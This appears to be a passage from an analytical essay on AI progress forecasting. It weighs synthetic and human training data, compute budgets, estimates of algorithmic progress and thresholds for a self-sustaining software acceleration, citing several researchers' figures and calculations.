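The synthetic documents gave between 42 and 58 per cent of the improvement that the extra human text gave. This is some of the best evidence that a laboratory could get more out of text it already has. Human text still made up most of the training tokens in every case. The synthetic share was 37.5 per cent in the smaller experiment. In the larger ones, it was 12.5 per cent for the smaller model and 25 per cent for the bigger one.

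The gain is roughly what a few times more human text would give. In the smaller experiment, the amount of distinct human text went from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of that amount, 42 per cent of the improvement corresponds to

20^0.42 ≈ 3.5

times as much text. The true figure is probably lower. Muennighoff's results on repetition suggest that 50 billion tokens read four times would already be almost as good as 200 billion, so most of the improvement should come early. On predicting held-out web text, the smaller model in the trillion-token experiments got only about a sixth of the benefit of more human text.

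One of the synthetic documents shows how a model can introduce errors. The original was a forum post about San Diego coffee houses, in which a user complained that the baristas at Café Lestat couldn't make a good espresso. The model turned it into an enthusiastic article that called Café Lestat a standout and its baristas amazing. In the smaller experiment, 15.1 per cent of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8 per cent of the real ones. The error rate for synthetic documents fell to 6.5 per cent with the 6-billion-parameter model. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but no model could find out for itself whether the coffee was good.

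Yang ran this process only once. In an acceleration, the improved model would write the next set of documents. Nobody has shown how many rounds of this would keep helping if the original documents stayed the same.

### The computing power it takes

Comparing models by the number of tokens they trained on leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic tokens, which matters when the number of chips is fixed.

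Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research computing budgets went to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, they took total spending from documents the companies published before selling shares in January 2026, and estimated the cost of each released model from the computation it needed. For OpenAI, they used figures from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

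| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models, basic research and synthetic data. None of the three companies has published how much went to synthetic data, so the estimates show only that the amount could be large. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain. Without the company's video models, its share falls to about 12 per cent. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so for all three companies, final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, which is what these figures measure.

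The only evidence on the share of computing used to generate data is the guesses of around 20 per cent that Transformer reported and the example of Olmo 3, where synthetic data took more chip-hours than training the largest model. Training takes about 6 calculations per parameter for each token, and writing a token takes about 2. Chips also work less efficiently when they generate text. If they are half as efficient, a rough calculation suggests that writing a token takes about two thirds as much chip time as training a model of the same size on it.

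Rewording therefore takes little compute. If a 3-billion-parameter model rewrites text for a model 100 times its size, the writing takes less than 1 per cent as much compute as the training. Hard reasoning problems take much more, because the laboratory needs its best model and throws away most of the attempts. If it keeps one attempt in ten, each token it keeps takes nearly seven times as much compute to write as to train on. An isolated laboratory would depend most on this compute-intensive data, since rewording can't take it beyond what it already has.

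### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton thinks the turn to synthetic data is "just a big mistake", and The Next Web reports the reasons he gave in a podcast interview. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning and now runs his own laboratory. Anna Rogers disputes that his "bitter lesson" applies to language.

Sutton argues that the world is always far bigger than any model of it, so a simulation leaves out almost everything. He says this is especially true of other people's minds. A model can write a thousand conversations between a doctor and a patient, but the patient will hide only what the model predicts patients hide. Sutton wants AI systems to learn from experience instead, by acting in the world and seeing what happens.

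He also objects that somebody has to decide what synthetic data to generate, which brings back human judgement, contrary to the bitter lesson. This describes current practice well. The SYNTH researchers chose which articles to start from and how often a question should have no good answer, and Yang designed every part of EntiGraph by hand.

The Next Web replies that laboratories get the most from synthetic data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and that Sutton's argument applies least in those fields. It also cites Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing and thinks they are worth improving. Sutton would rather build something like an animal that learns from its own life. If Karpathy is right, text that helps a model learn more from human writing is useful even if it contains no new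 experience.

Sutton's objection is weaker for AI research, where an AI system that trains a small model and measures the result is already learning from experience in his sense. AI systems could also take over choosing what data to generate, and test their choices by training models on that data. The objection is much stronger for nursing, teaching or sales, where the experience has to involve people outside the laboratory.

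## How much of AI progress has come from data, and what that does to forecasts

Forecasts of a software-only acceleration usually start from the past rate of software improvement and estimate how much faster it would be if AI systems did the research. The standard measure of that rate is "algorithmic progress", the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose a model that scored 60 per cent on some test took 900 units of computing power to train in 2022, and an equally good one took 100 units in 2024. Training would have become nine times as efficient in two years, or a factor of three each year.

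This measure of algorithmic progress includes every improvement other than added computing power, so it includes better training data. If much of that data came from people, AI systems in an isolated data centre would lose one source of past progress, and forecasts based on the old rate would overestimate how fast AI would improve there.

### A suspiciously high rate

The best-known estimate is that software becomes three times as efficient each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by fitting a statistical model to data on more than 200 language models, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho (2026) now guesses that the gain is about tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold.

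Ho finds these rates suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the newer model's software would be about a million times as efficient. Their designs differ in several ways, but those differences don't obviously explain a factor of a million. Ho thinks better data explains part of the gap, and a few inventions that become more valuable as models get bigger may explain another part.

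AI researcher Beren Millidge's main example in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having practically the same architecture and training setup. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and includes vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in people's IQ scores over the twentieth century. Llama 2 may still know more about subjects that aren't tested, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

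Millidge admits that his argument rests on experience in the field and is in theory "just vibes". The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 also doesn't isolate the quality of the data, because Qwen3 learned from much more text, which takes more computing power. As an experiment, he suggests training old and new model designs on old and new data, using the same amount of computing power each time.

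### An experiment on old and new data

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a small version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe (the model's design and training settings) and one public collection of text. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest pair was UltraFineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of web pages, and the recipe for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They trained small models using the combinations of recipe and text, then gave them ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

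They then worked out how much less computing power a newer recipe or collection needed to match the older one's score. At a budget of 10¹⁹ calculations, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain and the newer recipe a 3.7-fold gain. In logarithms, the share that came from data is

log 12 / (log 12 + log 3.7) ≈ 66 per cent.

This split is less certain than it looks. Multiplying the two gains gives a 44-fold gain, but when Patel and Han measured the newest recipe and data together, they found only about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The results also depend on the tests. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests consist of questions in ordinary English.

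The largest models in the experiment used about five million times less computing power than Epoch AI's estimate for the biggest models of early 2024. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also point out that many improvements in model design did little to improve efficiency at small scale but made it possible to train much larger models without the process breaking down.

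Forecasts depend heavily on what kind of data improved. Most of the collections are different selections from Common Crawl, and the experiment didn't cover expert answers, RL environments or synthetic data. It therefore mainly measured how much better developers had become at choosing from text they could already get. AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could improve the selection themselves by training small models on different selections and comparing the results. So a software-only acceleration could continue this kind of progress for a while, although filtering can improve a fixed collection only so far.

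Software can also improve a lot when the data stays the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition, participants train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on a fixed training text. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that participants had made training 31 times as fast between May 2024 and March 2026. Most of the speedup came from adopting existing methods. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas contributed another factor of 3.0, and new ideas contributed a factor of 1.6.

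### Inventions that need more computing power

Some of what looks like steady progress may come from a few old inventions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, the network design they replaced. According to Ho's summary, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ calculations would make it more than 20,000 times as efficient.

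A laboratory could therefore invent nothing for five years and still appear to make rapid algorithmic progress, because it would gain more from the Transformer as it added chips. If it stopped adding chips, this source of progress would stop.

The extrapolation is long, since Gundlach and colleagues tested nothing above 10¹⁸ calculations. Fogelson, one of the co-authors, says they do not claim that data must explain the rest of the progress, though some people read the study that way. The past may also be a poor guide to what researchers would do if chips were scarce. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to build large models. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well without more of it.

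Nobody knows how easily extra research labour could make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of four laboratories. Labour appeared to be a good substitute when they measured the total computing power available for research, but no substitute at all when they measured how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the best models.

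### Better data or better learners

Even when statistics suggest that models now get more out of each token, there are two possible reasons. The data term in the formula for a model's prediction penalty is *B*/*D*^*β*, where *D* is the number of tokens. If a newer model learns three times as much from each token, the term becomes

*B*/(3*D*)^*β*.

The factor of 3 could come from better tokens or from an algorithm that learns more from the same tokens, and the formula is the same either way.

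If outside suppliers provided the better tokens, an isolated laboratory's gains could stop. If the gains came from algorithms, further progress would let the laboratory do more with its existing data, and it would be less likely to run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues for this more optimistic view.

That study did attribute most of the improvement to more efficient use of data rather than of parameters. But Ho now calls this "pretty weak evidence", because small changes in how they fitted the model sometimes reversed the result. He also thinks the result is consistent with Millidge's view. Kim, Mandal and their colleagues got more out of a fixed amount of text, which shows that better learning algorithms are possible, but their experiments were small and used a lot of computing power.

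### How quickly rivals catch up

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that how quickly rivals catch up is also a sign that data drives progress. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best models that anyone can download had been about four months behind the best closed ones. Patel reasons that a rival can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but can't copy its training tricks this way. If the tricks mattered most, he would expect rivals to be further behind.

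Four months is a short lag given how much less some of these rivals spend. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025 was more than ten times that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If software became ten times as efficient each year, a laboratory training with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be about a year behind. The comparison is rough because the spending also covers experiments and serving customers, but it suggests that rivals benefit from more than general progress in software.

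Patel's inference is flawed because distillation copies a model's abilities regardless of what produced them. Suppose a leading laboratory improves its model only by inventing a better training algorithm. The model's answers get better, and a rival that trains on them gets some of the benefit without knowing that the algorithm exists. So rivals could catch up quickly even if data had contributed nothing to the leader's progress.

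Training tricks also spread by routes other than distillation. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the gap widening when a laboratory makes a breakthrough, such as the first reasoning models, and closing as others work out how it was done. Distillation helps the gap close faster.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimate that advances shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. Some developers also had large advantages of their own, especially with small models. But Mertens and colleagues count good datasets, teacher models and skilled engineering together as part of this advantage, so they can't tell which mattered most. At the frontier,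 they attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to the amount of computing power.

The short lag is good evidence that laboratories can copy one another, but we can learn little from it about what made the leaders better.

### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues built a model to work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. In what they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. Data is a separate input to capabilities, alongside algorithms and training compute. If good data ran short, better algorithms would add less capability and the loop would weaken.

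They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Progress sustains itself if

*r* × *s* × *k* > 1,

where:

- *r*, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
- *s* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index.
- *k* is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms).

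Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so *r* is 1. They estimate *k* at about 6.5, so *s* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. In other words, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, which has to be enough to triple research effort again.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Early evidence didn't clearly show that AI made engineers any faster at that time. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI had raised their output fourfold. Spreading that over 16 points gives

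4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 per cent per point. The survey was about another model, Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. On the other hand, 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they think the effect of each extra point is growing.

Two of the paper's co-authors, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR. They don't think the evidence for any bottleneck, including data, is strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

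### If outside data stopped improving

The threefold rate in this calibration comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, so it includes any gains from better data. An illustration shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of the threefold yearly gain, in logarithms, came from outside data that then stops improving. Efficiency would grow by √3, or about 1.73-fold a year, while research effort still tripled. The return to research would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the threshold would rise to

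1 / (0.5 × 6.5) ≈ 31 per cent.

Each year of progress would then add only about 3.6 points to the index, and that gain would have to be enough to triple research effort.

The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. Only its first row comes from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Share lost when outside data stops improving | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
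| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold | None | 1 | 15% |
| Threefold | Half | 0.5 | 31% |
| Threefold | Two thirds | 0.33 | 46% |
| Tenfold | None | 2.1 | 7% |
| Tenfold | Half | 1.05 | 15% |

The illustration assumes that the gain from outside data disappears completely and that nothing replaces it. If AI systems could make the missing data or learn to do without it, as Davidson expects, some of the lost return would come back. The illustration also assumes that new algorithms would raise capabilities as much as before even without new data. If the algorithms needed new data to work well, the threshold would be even higher.

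Nobody has measured what share of past progress came from outside data. Patel and Han's figure of two thirds overstates what outside data contributed in their experiment, because most of it came from better filtering, which AI systems could continue. But the experiment left out post-training, where laboratories use most of the data they buy from experts, so two thirds isn't an upper limit on the overall share.

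The total rate of progress matters at least as much as the share that came from data. With Ho's tenfold rate and no loss, the threshold would be 7 per cent, below the current estimate of 9 per cent. This doesn't show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because Ho's rate includes recent gains from post-training, and research effort may also have grown faster in those years, which would lower the return. Some of the gain may also depend on growing computing power, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer.

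Ho therefore thinks existing forecasts make two opposing errors. They use too low a rate of software progress, and they ignore how much of that progress needed more chips. On balance, he now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before his review, but still possible. He adds that a shortage of chips might matter less if better data was the main cause of past progress, because AI systems could perhaps start an explosion just by building better RL environments.

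Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction. To them, better filtering of pre-training text seems like a one-time gain, while developers are only beginning to learn how to build good RL environments, and AI systems could help. Millidge is more pessimistic. He thinks today's models' need for so many expert examples shows that they lack an essential part of general learning, so he now expects advanced AI slightly later.

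With access to the outside world, AI progress could also bring in more data. A more capable model earns more money, which pays for more experts, and its users produce more examples. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop, but they expect it to be slower than the core loop because it depends on the wider economy.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" AI capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The core feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, requires only the narrow kind.

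If each new model were twice as good at designing training methods but hardly any better at nursing, because nobody has recorded how nurses work, AI research could accelerate for years with little effect on hospitals. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of uneven acceleration more likely in the near future than an acceleration of all capabilities at once. They expect the fastest progress in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

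This is close to Reed's view that most of the early benefits would be confined to software. But a narrow acceleration could become broad if it produced an algorithm that learns new jobs from little data, which is the second stage of Davidson's scenario. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility too, though they think AI systems might be good at small, measurable improvements and still miss the major breakthroughs such an algorithm would require.

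Progress could also stall within AI research. If AI systems improve only some parts of training a model, the remaining parts limit the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", a fast acceleration that ends when the parts AI can't improve become the bottleneck. Choosing the right data for a large model could be one of those parts, because testing the choice requires an expensive training run.

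### How much AI research AI systems do

Most measurements of how far automation has progressed come from the laboratories, which have an interest in appearing to be ahead. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also reports a fourfold increase in output, based on a March poll of 130 research staff, and expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

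AI systems do best when someone else has set a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold.

Anthropic also tested research judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A Claude model that was shown how each session ended judged whether the person or the AI had suggested the better next step. It picked Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it picked the AI's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time.

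OpenAI's published evidence is mostly about how much it uses AI. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds the models valuable, but it doesn't show how much they speed up research.

One of a few outside checks is an analysis of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The share of working days on which contributors merged code representing a very large amount of effort rose from 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later.

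In July, METR (2026) compared the cost of human and AI work on the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimates that people need roughly $2,500 worth of labour to make training 1 per cent faster. In preliminary tests, which cost more than $10,000, AI agents were better value than people only on budgets below a threshold somewhere between zero and $3,000. On such a budget, people would make training about 1 per cent faster at most.

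This result is much less impressive than the 52-fold speed-up, probably because the starting points were so different. Anthropic says the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and the speedrun's participants had already been improving their code for two years. The agents found a few easy improvements and then made little progress. Frontier laboratories have probably done just as much work on their main training code, so the gains still available there may be closer to those in the speedrun.
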